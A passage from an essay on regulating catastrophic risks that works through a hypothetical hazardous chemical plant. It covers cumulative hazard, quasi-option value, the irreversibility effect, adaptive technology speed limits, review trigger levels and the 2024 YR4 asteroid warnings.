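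Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that if it falls in proportion to 1/t^κ, κ must be greater than 1. At κ = 1 the cumulative hazard still grows without limit, but it can grow so slowly that this hardly matters. For example, if the yearly risk starts at one in 1,000 and falls to 1/n of that in year n, ruin is eventually certain, but the cumulative risk after a billion years is only 2.1 percent.

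Calling ruin inevitable also leaves out how soon it comes. If other dangers give humanity a constant one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, its expected future is a million years, and it will eventually go extinct with or without the plant. Running the plant forever at a risk of one in a billion per year would shorten that expected future by about 1,000 years. This loss is large but finite, so people can compare it with the benefits.

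Taleb and colleagues also argue that harm lasting forever is infinite and so outweighs any possible gain. Like Weitzman's unlimited losses, this would rule out every option with any chance of ruin. They avoid that result by treating some natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. By the statistical rule of three, however, we can conclude from that survival with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about one in a billion, a limit no lower than the plant's threshold.

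Their case is stronger when they warn that evidence of ruin arrives too late to be useful, and that taking a series of "one-off" risks amounts to a policy. People should judge that policy by its total risk, which may be small or large.

### When people control the hazard

Whether a hazard falls often depends on what people do about it. In 1976 the economist Maureen Cropper modelled a society whose pollution might cross an unknown threshold, after which its well-being would drop to zero. Later models follow a stock, such as the fish in a sea or the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, that people can run down or build up and that may affect the chance of a collapse. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) found that this work often concluded that the threat of catastrophe can make it optimal to take more from nature rather than less.

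A fishery shows why. Without any risk of collapse, the owner should keep the stock at the size where one more fish would add growth equal to the interest rate. With Polasky and colleagues' illustrative growth curve and 5 percent interest, the best stock is 47.5 percent of what the sea can support. If there is also a 5 percent chance each year that all the fish die, whatever the owner does, a fish must add 10 percent growth to be worth leaving in the sea, and the best stock falls to 45 percent. The owner catches more because the fish may not be there next year.

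If a larger stock makes collapse less likely, the owner also has a reason to catch less. This reason can be stronger or weaker than the reason to catch more, a trade-off Clarke and Reed studied for pollution in 1994. In the fishery, the reason to catch less is stronger if increasing the stock by 1 percent of the sea's capacity lowers the yearly risk of collapse by more than 0.02 percentage points.

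The result also depends on what the catastrophe destroys. Polasky and colleagues compare a total collapse with a "regime shift" after which the fish survive but reproduce more slowly:

| Catastrophe | Owner cannot affect the risk | A larger stock lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| All the fish die | Catch more | Either is possible |
| The fish reproduce more slowly | No change | Catch less |

De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, find the same contrast for pollution. A constant chance of a "doomsday" that ends all economic activity works like a higher discount rate, so it favours pollution now over a clean environment later. If the event would instead make pollution permanently more harmful, it is always best to pollute less in response to the threat. When the risk rises steeply with pollution, the best pollution level before the event can be lower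 than the best level afterwards, because polluting less also makes the event less likely.

These models' perverse result for doomsday events, such as human extinction, comes from a hazard that nobody can reduce. It doesn't support letting the plant grow, because the plant's hazard is proportional to its output and disappears if production stops. *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 2007) concludes that, because people can control the hazard, they should phase out greenhouse gas emissions.

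Sometimes the best policy is a fixed stopping level. In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, Tsur and Zemel distinguish a catastrophe that happens at a definite but unknown level from one that random events can trigger at any time. In the first case, every level already reached has proved safe, so staying at any of them carries no risk.

Suppose the company stores its material in one pile, which will explode at some critical size. The company knows only that this size is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes. If a pile of x tonnes hasn't exploded, the next tonne has a chance of about 1 in (100 − x) of setting it off. If an explosion would cost 50 times as much as an extra tonne is worth, the company should stop at 50 tonnes, where that chance reaches 1 in 50. But if it already has 60 tonnes, it should keep them, because 60 has proved safe and a smaller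 pile would be no safer. Tsur and Zemel call a range of levels where it is best to stay at the current level an "equilibrium interval". They also found one for atmospheric pollution in *Accounting for global warming risks*.

When triggers are random, a level that carries some risk can never be proved safe. This applies to the plant, because each batch poses a new risk. If the plant holds output at a million batches a year, roughly where it meets the threshold, it still runs a one-in-a-billion risk every year. Under the break-even rule, each batch must bring at least $80 in benefits, so a million batches is the best yearly output only if the millionth batch is worth about $80 and later ones are worth less.

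### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

The pile is dangerous only while it is growing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a step risk, because the danger comes from moving to a new level. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, such as living on a planet without defences against asteroids. Gan points out that slowing an advance adds months of state risk without changing the step risk, while a pause stops the step risk but not the state risk.

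For a step risk, a limit per recipe and a budget for the whole series work better than a yearly cap. Suppose the company wants to try ten new recipes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe the first time anyone makes it. If it tries all ten in one year, it breaks a cap of one in a billion per year. If it tries one a year for ten years, it complies, but the total risk is still ten in a billion. The slower schedule is safer only if the company uses the time to make the later recipes less dangerous or to find out that it should not try them.

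Speed can also change the danger of each step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of technological development raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time, so the total hazard stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total doubles, as might happen if inspectors cannot keep up. If ζ is ½, the total falls by 29 percent, as might happen if the same monitoring equipment can watch several experiments at once.

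### A risk that rises, peaks and falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model covers the state risk from technology as a whole. The hazard rises as technology advances and falls as society gives up consumption for safety. At first people are too poor to want to give up any consumption, so they spend nothing on safety and the hazard grows. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they eventually spend enough on safety to make the hazard fall.

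In one simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the first year stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year after 75 years, peaks after about 100 and then declines. The chance of surviving forever, counted from year 75 and leaving out natural disasters, is about 65 percent. This is not a forecast, because they chose the settings partly to match a well-known 0.1 percent estimate and partly to make the graph clear. With the same settings, technology eventually allows consumption to grow by 2 percent a year, but people put part of that growth into safety, so consumption grows by only 0.8 percent and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent a year. Survival is possible only if γ, the curvature of utility that Jones also uses, is above 1, because otherwise safety spending never grows fast enough.

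A hazard of 0.1 percent a year is a million times the plant's threshold, but freezing technology at that point would keep the hazard there forever and eventually make catastrophe certain. This is a serious objection to applying one fixed cap to all technology. In the model, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because society skips ten dangerous years. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high.

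The objection doesn't help the company much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because the hazard falls as a result of strict regulation. The result also depends on safety policy responding to the danger. In one of their counterexamples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. One plant's growth does little to make the world richer or more careful, so a company that wants to temporarily exceed the threshold needs evidence that its own risk will later fall.

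The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that people can assume such a fall even for humanity as a whole. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he examines Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom counts the 10^16 people who could live if humanity lasted another billion years. Over those ten million centuries, a constant risk of r per century gives a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − r)^10,000,000, which is nearly 1 for almost any r. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many people who work on these dangers put the current risk above 10 percent per century. Thorstad therefore argues that Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would require an enormous improvement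 in safety in every century.

Commenters on the post objected that the risk need not be constant. If humanity faces a few dangerous centuries followed by a very safe period, a small improvement now could still save a vast number of future lives. Thorstad replied that the claim that risk will fall needs an argument, because technology is supposed to be the source of the danger and it keeps advancing. He is right that those who make the claim must defend it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model offers one possible argument, but not evidence that the risk will fall. Thorstad's calculation also helps in judging the plant's threshold. A constant total risk of one in a billion per year would give humanity a 37 percent chance of lasting a billion years. At ten in a billion per year, the chance would be 1 in 22,000.

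### Doing nothing while the risk is small

If the government could close the plant instantly later, closing it early would prevent very little harm. The first five years of production carry a cumulative risk of 45 in a trillion, or about 0.4 expected deaths. If the material is useful, that is a good case for letting the plant run.

But the argument depends on being able to stop quickly. Suppose that closing the plant takes three years of court cases and negotiations, and that output keeps doubling in the meantime. If the government starts when the plant reaches the threshold, the rate will be eight in a billion per year by the time production ends. Those three years add ten in a billion to the cumulative risk, or 81 expected deaths, which is seven times as much as all the earlier years combined. To end production by the time the rate reaches the threshold, the government would have to start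 when the rate is an eighth of the threshold, after seven years. The purpose of a trigger level is to set this earlier starting point. As Gan notes, a late pause does not undo a breach that happened before it began.

Commitments can have the same effect as slow courts. After five years, the plant's hazard rate is 32 in a trillion per year, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Suppose a customer then offers a contract that obliges the company to keep doubling its output for another ten years. The next year of production carries a risk of 46 in a trillion, but the whole contract carries a risk of 47 in a billion, a thousand times as much. The government should judge the contract by its total risk, because once it is signed, nobody can easily decide about each year separately.

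Dependence on the material can make the plant hard to shut even without a contract. If hospitals start using it in place of an older material, and the factories that make the older one close, shutting the plant will be more disruptive every year, and most disruptive when the risk is highest. A government that lets the plant grow for now could require the company to pay for keeping some of the older factories open.

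## Irreversibility and the value of learning before acting

The ten-year contract carries a total risk of 47 in a billion, or 376 expected deaths among eight billion people. If its benefits are worth 500 lives, its net value is 124 lives, so under the break-even rule the government should let the company sign.

Now suppose chemists are about to measure a property of the material that will show, within a year, whether the runaway reaction is physically possible. They currently put the chance at 50 percent. If the reaction is possible, the contract will cause 752 expected deaths, and if it is impossible, none. The customer will wait for the result, but a year's delay would reduce the benefits from 500 lives to 450. The table shows the net value of each choice, in lives.

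| Choice | Reaction impossible | Reaction possible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | +500 | −252 | +124 |
| Wait a year, then sign whatever the result | +450 | −302 | +74 |
| Wait a year, then sign only if the reaction is impossible | +450 | 0 | +225 |

Being able to use the result raises the value of waiting from 74 lives to 225. The difference of 151 lives is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because information may arrive before people have to make it. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how to correct the usual rule so that a project goes ahead now only if its net value is greater than the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to start later without new information. Here that sum is 151 + 74 = 225 lives and the contract's net value is 124, so the company should wait. Investors often use a related figure, the Dixit-Pindyck option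 value, which measures the net gain from waiting, here 225 − 124 = 101 lives.

Waiting is better only because the contract is binding. If the company could cancel for free after a bad result, signing now would be worth about 250 lives.

### How much the cut-off falls

Compared with waiting for the result, signing now gains 50 lives if the reaction is impossible and loses 252 if it is possible. If p is the chance that the reaction is possible, the two choices are equally good when 50 × (1 − p) = 252 × p, or p = 16.6 percent. The contract's total risk would then be about 16 in a billion. Without the measurement, the break-even rule would allow a risk of 500 ÷ 8 billion, or 62.5 in a billion, so the prospect of learning more makes the cut-off about four times stricter.

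When the possible loss L is much larger than the benefit B, the corrected cut-off is roughly c ÷ L, where c is the benefit lost by delaying. The break-even rule uses the whole benefit B instead of c. If a study will settle the question, people who wait for it lose only c, because they can still have the rest of the benefit if the activity proves safe. Suppose a project would save 500 lives but would certainly kill everyone if the reaction is possible, and a year's delay would mean saving 50 fewer lives. The cut-off then falls from 62.5 in a billion to about 6 in a billion. If none of the benefit were lost by delaying, any risk at all would be a reason to wait. If the offer were now or never, waiting would lose the whole benefit and the break-even rule would apply again.

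The size of the correction also depends on how good the study is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if people cannot learn more in the meantime. If the chemists' test would detect a real danger half the time, waiting would be worth about 150 lives, which is still better than signing. If the test would detect it less than a third of the time, the company should sign now.

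By the same logic, the company has almost no reason to cut this year's ordinary production. Skipping a batch forfeits its benefit instead of postponing it, and making the batch leaves next year's choices open unless the catastrophe happens. Each batch still has to pass the break-even test on current evidence. The quasi-option value matters for commitments, such as contracts, that would stop people from acting on what they learn.

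### The irreversibility effect

The idea comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), whose paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* studied a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it permanently. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both papers found that expecting to learn more about the future benefits strengthens the case for preservation now. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Developing at once can still be right if the immediate gain is large enough.

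*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) sets out the assumptions behind these results. The decision-maker is risk-neutral, and information arrives by itself as time passes. Henry also assumes that people must develop all of the area or none of it. Arrow and Fisher allow partial development, but because their benefits rise linearly with the area developed, the best choice is still all or nothing. Under these conditions, expecting information is never a reason to develop more. The plant's contract meets these conditions because the company must either sign or not, and the example values every life equally.

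The effect is less certain to hold when people choose how much of an activity to do. The economist Larry Epstein published a test for such cases in 1980, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains and re-examines it. The test is based on how much one more unit of today's activity adds to, or takes away from, future well-being. People who expect to learn should do less of the activity now if learning would on average make that contribution smaller, and more if learning would make it larger.

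In Epstein's counterexample, a person spreads her wealth over three periods and learns in the second how well her remaining savings will grow. Saving more at the start keeps her options open, because she can't recover money she has already spent. The irreversibility effect therefore implies that she should save more if she expects to learn the rate of return. But whether she should depends on how willing she is to move consumption between periods.

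Suppose her later savings will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. If she is quite willing to shift consumption (γ = ½, where γ is Jones's measure of the curvature of utility), expecting to learn raises her initial saving from 71.9 to 73.8 percent of her wealth. If she prefers steady consumption (γ = 2), expecting to learn lowers her initial saving from 71.1 to 70.3 percent, because she knows she will manage her later savings better and can afford to spend a little more now.

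Narain and colleagues attribute this failure to an unwillingness to shift consumption over time, not to a dislike of risk. Standard utility functions tie the two together, so the team ran simulations with preferences that separate them. Learning reduced saving only when people were reluctant to shift consumption, regardless of how much they disliked risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the irreversibility effect holds whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

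The savings problem is less of a special case than Narain and colleagues suggest. With standard utility functions, Epstein's saver keeps fewer options open when γ is above 1. Jones's more cautious results come from curves with a γ of 2 or 3, and long-run survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model requires a γ above 1.

### When expected scientific progress justifies caution

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people should use less of a possibly harmful product today because they expect to know more about it later. In their model, people use the product in two periods, and the harm depends on their total use, as it does with asbestos or carbon dioxide. Between the two periods, researchers may learn how harmful the product is.

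The prospect of better research has two opposing effects on how much of the product people choose to use now. They will be able to use more of it if it is safe and less if it isn't, so they expect to be better off in future and have less reason to hold back now. But their future exposure will also depend on what the research finds, which makes their future well-being harder to predict. People who respond to uncertainty by building up reserves will therefore want to use less of the product now.

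Gollier and colleagues found that expected research justifies more caution today only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. With the standard utility curves, the condition holds when γ is below 1, which means that if people's consumption doubled, an extra dollar would still be worth more than half as much to them. At a γ of exactly 1, it would be worth half as much, the two effects would cancel out, and expected research would make no difference to what people should do today.

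In one of their simulations, two levels of harm are equally likely, and research will change the chance of the higher one to either 30 or 70 percent. With a γ of ½, the prospect of this research reduces present consumption from 10 units to 4. If people also cannot remove what has already built up, consumption falls below 2. With a γ of 2, and if people can remove what has built up, the prospect of research increases present consumption.

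Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares. Expected scientific progress therefore does not support a general rule of early prevention. They also show that for any curve outside the standard family, some combination of risk and improvement in research makes people less cautious.

Narain and colleagues object that the condition is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. They are right about cases in which irreversibility restricts later choices. In Gollier and colleagues' own simulation with such a restriction and a γ of 2, slightly better research reduces consumption at one point and increases it at another. Without the restriction, however, the condition determines whether better research reduces consumption for the standard curves.

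None of this weakens the case for delaying the plant's contract, which is an all-or-nothing choice. It matters more for a regulator deciding how far to cut a pollutant that builds up gradually. That regulator needs to justify early cuts by the expected damage, because the fact that scientists will know more later isn't a sufficient reason.

### Precaution can be irreversible too

Safety measures can also commit people to something they later regret. Suppose the government could build a permanent shield around the plant at a cost worth 100 lives. The shield will prevent 240 expected deaths if the reaction is possible and none if it isn't. At even odds, building it now has a net value of 120 − 100 = 20 lives. If the government waits a year for the chemists' result, the shield will prevent only 220 expected deaths, but the government will build it only if the reaction is possible. Waiting is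 then worth ½ × (220 − 100) = 60 lives, so the quasi-option value is now a reason to delay the precaution.

Climate policy involves the same conflict. Countries that cut emissions quickly may scrap power stations they later find they could have kept, while those that delay may have to scrap even more in a hurry. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that people who invest in pollution control and then learn that the damage is low cannot immediately get their money back. Fisher and Narain (2003) modelled both kinds of irreversibility in *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility*. Unrecoverable spending on emission cuts lowered the best initial investment, while greenhouse gases that stay in the air raised it. In their 2002 working paper on the same model, unrecoverable spending had a much stronger effect than the lasting gases.

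That ranking need not hold for human extinction, which would also destroy the power stations and everyone who might want them. But the difference comes from the size of the loss, and calling a loss irreversible doesn't establish its size. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If hospital patients die while the government studies the plant's material, their deaths are irreversible too. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay can gradually reduce a benefit or lose it altogether.

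A temporary limit on output is often better than a permanent shield or a permanent ban, because the government can lift it if later evidence is reassuring. It is a poor choice if the company would lose its trained staff while the limit is in force, or if a rival with worse safety would take over the market. The government has to weigh those losses when deciding whether to wait.

### Why trial and error fails

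People usually make new technologies safe by using them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Each accident is a loss, but what people learn from it makes later accidents less likely. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so people can learn only from the trials in which it didn't happen, and these reveal very little.

In the plant's first year, the chance of catastrophe is two in a trillion if the reaction is possible. A year without a catastrophe therefore lowers the chance that the reaction is possible only from 50 percent to 49.99999999995 percent. People would learn more by running more batches, but only by exposing themselves to more danger. By Bayes' rule, surviving a trial multiplies the odds that the reaction is possible by the chance of surviving if it is. To make those odds ten times smaller by survival alone, people would have to run a trial that had a 90 percent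 chance of killing them if the reaction were possible.

Starting small helps if small trials cause small accidents. A chemist can test a new explosive by the gram because an unexpected explosion of one gram will not destroy the city. In the plant, one batch can start a reaction that spreads around the world, so a small trial makes the catastrophe less likely but no smaller. The company can still learn from production if the batches provide other evidence, such as unexpected heat. Feynman criticized the Shuttle managers for treating such evidence, the eroded seals, as proof of safety, and the company could make the same mistake.

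### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assume that information arrives while people wait, but sometimes it arrives only if they act. A country may not find out whether it has oil until it drills, and a forester may not learn how a species responds to logging until someone cuts down some trees. Attanasi and Montesano report earlier work by Miller and Lad and by Freeman showing that if development is the only source of information, it is best to develop at least a small part of the area now, because people would learn nothing by waiting.

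In Attanasi and Montesano's model, people can learn in both ways, and clearing more of a natural area makes them more likely to learn its value. The chance to test part of the area can save some of it, even though learning by clearing may seem certain to encourage destruction.

For example, suppose that keeping a forest for one more year yields 0.3 units less than clearing it now. In the following year, the forest will be worth either 1 unit more than the cleared land or 2 units less, with equal probability. If nothing is cleared, scientists have a 50 percent chance of finding out which in time. It is then best to clear the whole forest, because keeping it loses 0.3 units and gains only ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25 units on average. Now suppose that clearing part of the forest raises the chance of finding out in proportion to the area cleared, reaching certainty if all of it is cleared. It is then best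 to clear 60 percent, which raises the chance to 80 percent and makes it worthwhile to keep the other 40 percent.

If keeping the forest cost only 0.1 units, the possibility of testing would have the opposite effect. It would be best to clear 20 percent of the forest if a test were possible, and to keep all of it otherwise. A test therefore leads to more preservation when the best choice without one is complete development, and to less when the best choice without one is to wait.

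These results apply to damage that stays within the part people test. For the plant's material, learning by waiting is far safer than learning by doing, as long as someone studies the chemistry in the meantime. Without that research, a pause has the drawbacks of a delay but not its main benefit.

### Speed limits for technology

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model of regulation. A firm has a technology that is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. In each period the firm decides how far to scale it up, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up increases the benefit to society if the technology is good and the harm if it is bad. The regulator and the firm both learn as the scale increases and as time passes, and the firm may learn more than the regulator. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because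 it may not bear all the harm or may receive an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or caps, and can adjust them as public information arrives. It doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants, so it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. That policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then forbids the firm to exceed that level, and imposes no tax below it. The limit tightens or loosens as the regulator learns. It already accounts for the quasi-option value, because the regulator's best plan allows for what it might learn later.

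The proof that this is the best guarantee has two parts. First, the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can do better for society than the regulator's own plan. So no policy can guarantee more than that plan achieves. Second, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the speed limit never does worse than the plan. The firm can depart from the plan only by going slower, and if a firm that is too fond of risk prefers to go slower, society has at least as much reason to prefer it.

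For example, suppose a regulator makes a single decision about whether to allow a technology that is worth 1 to society if it is good and −1 if it is bad. The firm gets the full benefit but bears only half of any harm. The regulator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the technology is good, so full use has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the regulator allows it. The firm then runs private tests, which have a one-in-four chance of lowering that probability to 30 percent and otherwise raise it to 83 percent. At 30 percent, the firm's expected payoff is 0.3 − ½ × 0.7 = −0.05, so it holds back. This saves society an expected loss of 0.4 a quarter of the time, which raises the average value from 0.4 to 0.5.

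The firm doesn't always hold back when it should. If bad news lowered the probability only to 40 percent, the firm would still expect to gain 0.1, and it would go ahead even though society would expect to lose 0.2. But the regulator would have gone ahead too, so society would be no worse off than under the regulator's plan.

Other policies can offer the same guarantee. For instance, a regulator could keep the speed limit and pay the firm a bonus for reaching it. But once the firm had started, the regulator would want to cancel the bonus, because it encourages a firm with bad news to keep going. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it with one that is at least as good in every case and better in some. They prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy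 that gives the best guarantee. Time consistency matters in practice because a firm has little reason to obey a rule that it expects the regulator to drop.

They add that going slowly gives people time to develop protective measures. The results still hold when the regulator plans for the possibility that a bad technology becomes good over time, if this happens more slowly at a large scale.

The model leaves out much of what makes catastrophic risks hard to regulate. It has only one firm, so no competitor can race ahead while that firm waits, and the regulator can enforce the limit perfectly. Most importantly, the harm is a per-period loss that society survives, so everyone can keep learning and making decisions afterwards. The theorems therefore do not cover a catastrophe that ends this process.

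The guarantee also does not cover errors in the regulator's estimate of the danger. If a flawed argument makes the regulator confident that a technology is safe, its plan will be too fast and the speed limit too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

The firm's private knowledge also protects society less when the firm bears little of the harm. In the example, a firm that bears half the harm holds back if it thinks the technology has less than a one-in-three chance of being good, but one that bears 1 percent holds back only if that chance is below about 1 percent. After a global catastrophe nobody would be left to sue the plant's owners, so only concern for their own lives and other people's would make them go slower than the law allows.

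## Standing estimates, review dates and triggers for action

An adaptive speed limit is only as accurate as the regulator's latest estimate of the danger. People often assess a new danger only once, before the activity starts, and rely on that assessment indefinitely. If an inspector cleared the plant in its first year after correctly estimating its risk at one in a trillion, that estimate would be a thousand times too low by year eleven.

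Something similar happened at Brookhaven, where the reviewers' bounds assumed that the collider would smash gold nuclei together for ten years. When Johnson wrote about it, the collider was in its fifteenth year. Engineers had upgraded it to make many times more collisions than its original design allowed, and physicists had also begun using copper and uranium, but nobody had done a new safety assessment. The bounds rise in proportion to the number of collisions, so ten times as many would raise a bound of 2 in a million to 2 in 100,000. Physicists at Brookhaven answered that the collisions so far had caused "no issue". Johnson objects that a dangerous strangelet could remain inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed, so a few years without visible harm are weak evidence of safety.

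### What a standing estimate contains

A standing estimate is a published probability that a named owner keeps up to date for as long as the activity continues. The table shows what such an estimate might contain for the plant in its fourth year, if the chemists' argument is sound.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 8 in a trillion (0 if the reaction is impossible, 16 in a trillion if it is possible) |
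| Unit | Chance per year that any of the company's plants causes the catastrophe |
| Reasoning | 8,000 batches a year, each with a 2-in-a-quadrillion risk if the reaction is possible, and a 50 percent chance that it is |
| Owner | A named official at the safety agency |
| Evidence that would change it | A measurement showing whether the reaction is possible, unexpected heat in a batch, or a change in output |

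Because the reasoning is explicit, the official can update one part without redoing the rest. The estimate doubles if the company makes 16,000 batches, and also if the chemists show the reaction is possible. Readers can see that the danger itself has grown only in the first case.

Naming the relevant evidence in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. An official who has already written that unexpected heat would raise the estimate can't easily treat it later as a sign of safety, the way the Shuttle's managers treated the eroded seals.

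### Setting the trigger level

If officials wait until the estimate reaches the threshold, they will act too late, because the risk keeps growing between reviews and while the plant shuts down. The estimate may also be too low. The trigger level allows for all of this:

trigger level = threshold ÷ (safety factor × growth over one review interval plus the stopping time)

If the risk grows at rate g, the review interval is R, and stopping takes S years, the growth term is e^(g(R + S)).

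Suppose officials review the plant every two years, closing it takes one year, and they want to be safe even if their estimate is ten times too low. The risk doubles each year, so it grows eightfold over those three years. The trigger level is therefore 10^−9 ÷ (10 × 8), or 1.25 in 100 billion per year. If the risk grows smoothly, it reaches the trigger level after about 3.6 years and the threshold itself after ten.

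In the worst case, a review finds the risk just below the trigger. Nobody looks again for two years, during which the risk quadruples, and it doubles once more while the plant shuts down. The estimate is then one in ten billion. If it was ten times too low, the true risk has just reached one in a billion. (The safety factor covers errors of this kind, but not a flawed safety argument.)

Inspectors can apply the rule without calculating a probability. At 10^−15 per batch, the trigger corresponds to 12,500 batches a year, which they can check in the company's records. The Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy (2022), a long-term plan for part of the New Zealand coast, similarly calls for signals and triggers so that communities can decide what to do before their sea defences stop meeting the standards they want.

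### How often to review

For the plant, the trigger comes 6.3 years before the threshold. The safety factor accounts for 3.3 of those years, the review interval for two and the stopping time for one. Each month cut from the review interval or the stopping time therefore lets the company grow for another month.

The next table keeps the first-year risk, the safety factor and the one-year stopping time the same, and varies the speed of growth.

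| Risk doubles every | Threshold reached after | Trigger reached, reviews every two years | Trigger reached, reviews every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19.9 years | 10.3 years | 12.0 years |
| 1 year | 10.0 years | 3.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 6 months | 5.0 years | 4 months | 2.1 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | before production starts | 5 months |

A review interval that suits slow growth can be useless for fast growth. One solution is to tie the interval to the doubling time. To keep the risk from more than quadrupling between reviews, officials should review the plant every two years if its risk doubles yearly, and every six months if it doubles every three months. But frequent reviews can't make up for slow courts. With a three-month doubling time, the risk grows sixteenfold during the year it takes to close the plant, so even officials who monitored it continuously would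 have to act after eight months.

Growth can also speed up between reviews. Suppose the plant is just below its trigger at one review, and its output then starts doubling every six months. By the time officials notice and close it, the risk has grown 64-fold instead of eightfold, and the true risk could be eight times the threshold. If the rules also required a review whenever output had quadrupled since the last one, officials would notice after one year, and the true risk would be at most twice the threshold.

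Events such as a new recipe, an unexpected reaction or the discovery of an error in the safety case should also prompt a review. Kent knew of no effort by the Brookhaven laboratory to obtain authorisation again after the reviewers corrected their report.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers already maintain standing estimates for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Two international groups share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks the objects and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) considers how to deflect them. The levels in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) specify what should happen and when:

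| Action | Chance of impact | Size of the object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | above 1 percent | over 10 metres | any |
| Start planning a space mission | above 1 percent | over 50 metres | within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | above 10 percent | over 20 metres | within 20 years |

SMPAG describes the 1 percent warning threshold as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late. It suits objects that could destroy a city, but taken literally it also applies to an asteroid ten kilometres across, which could cause human extinction. A 0.9 percent chance of extinction would mean 72 million expected deaths but would not require a warning. The threshold for extinction risks would have to be far lower.

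A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres across and had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes how teams at NASA, the European Space Agency and the Italian service NEODyS calculated that chance separately. Their estimates started at about 0.05 percent. In late January they were 0.5, 0.99 and 0.89 percent, and by 27 January all three were above 1 percent.

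Two days later, the network issued its first official warning outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) had most of the parts of a standing estimate. It gave a probability of 1.3 percent, the date and possible places of impact, and the names of the teams that made the calculation. The network also agreed to report again if the probability rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid became too faint to see, around April (IAWN, 2025).

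The probability peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell below 1 percent two days later. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, put it at 0.004 percent.

It is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall when an asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of the line. The chance of impact is 1.3 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. If the next observations exclude the part of the line where the Earth is, the chance drops to zero. Paul Chodas, the director of NASA's team, said on 22 January that the figure might reach 4 or 5 percent and that he hoped it would then fall to zero.

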